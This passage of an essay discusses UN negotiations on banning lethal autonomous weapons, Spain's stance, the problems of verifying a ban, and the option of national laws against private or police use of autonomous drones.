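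Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", ABC News reported. One diplomat pointed out that a protocol at least remained possible, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The campaigners' reading is more convincing because the new mandate runs until 2028, and any single state can still block a binding text at the end of it.

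Spain has supported international rules but has not been among the most active states. In 2022 it joined Germany, France and four other European countries in proposing that states renounce weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulate the rest. At a summit in March 2023 it joined Latin American governments in calling for a binding instrument. It was not one of the seven countries that proposed opening negotiations before the November conference. It is unclear whether Spain joined the October coalition of 50 states, because The Guardian names only six of them and Spain is not one of the six. Spain's 2022 position was narrower than a ban on every weapon that picks its own targets, because a commander might keep some control over such a weapon, for instance by limiting where it flies.

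### Whether a ban could work

Verification is the hardest practical problem. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a person's approval may look identical to one that does not, and an army could turn one into the other with a software update. In 2013, Jürgen Altmann and Mark Gubrud of ICRAC proposed that armies keep a sealed electronic record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered, which investigators could later check for tampering. These records would help to prove that somebody had approved a strike but could not show whether that person had thought about it, and a state at war might refuse to hand them over.

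Campaigners can also point out that states have banned weapons without inspections. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and no army has deployed such lasers on a large scale. But armies had little need of them, whereas drones that resist jamming are obviously useful. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which also lacked inspections, and secretly built an enormous germ warfare programme.

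The agreement of September 2026 weakens critics' earlier objection that killer robots couldn't be banned because nobody could define them. But states could still argue over how much human involvement takes a weapon outside the definition. The loose wording on human control in IDEES leaves the same question open.

The major powers' refusal is more a political obstacle than a technical one. According to Bot Mutiny, the United States largely prefers to let each state set its own controls under the existing laws of war, and Britain has also argued against new binding rules. Campaigners reply that willing states can go ahead without them, as they did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Løvold draws the same conclusion from the failure in Geneva. There is some demand for this. On 30 November, all parties on the Austrian parliament's foreign affairs committee backed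 a ban, as APA-OTS reported in *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026).

The mine treaty made mines disreputable, which reduced their use even by some countries that never joined. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia, which had never signed. This is a serious problem for Martínez Quirante's first warning. If fear of a rival drives the arms race, a treaty without the United States, Russia and China leaves most of that fear in place. It could still restrain smaller armies, and manufacturers that want to sell to them.

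Acting on her warning about private drones depends less on the great powers. The CCW deals with armed conflict, so even a strong protocol might not cover policing or private ownership. Parliaments can regulate both now, through the laws on firearms, explosives and aviation that she has taught for years. Spain could forbid private citizens to own autonomous weapons, and its police to use them, without waiting for consensus in Geneva. This would prevent the legal market she fears, though it would not stop a cartel.
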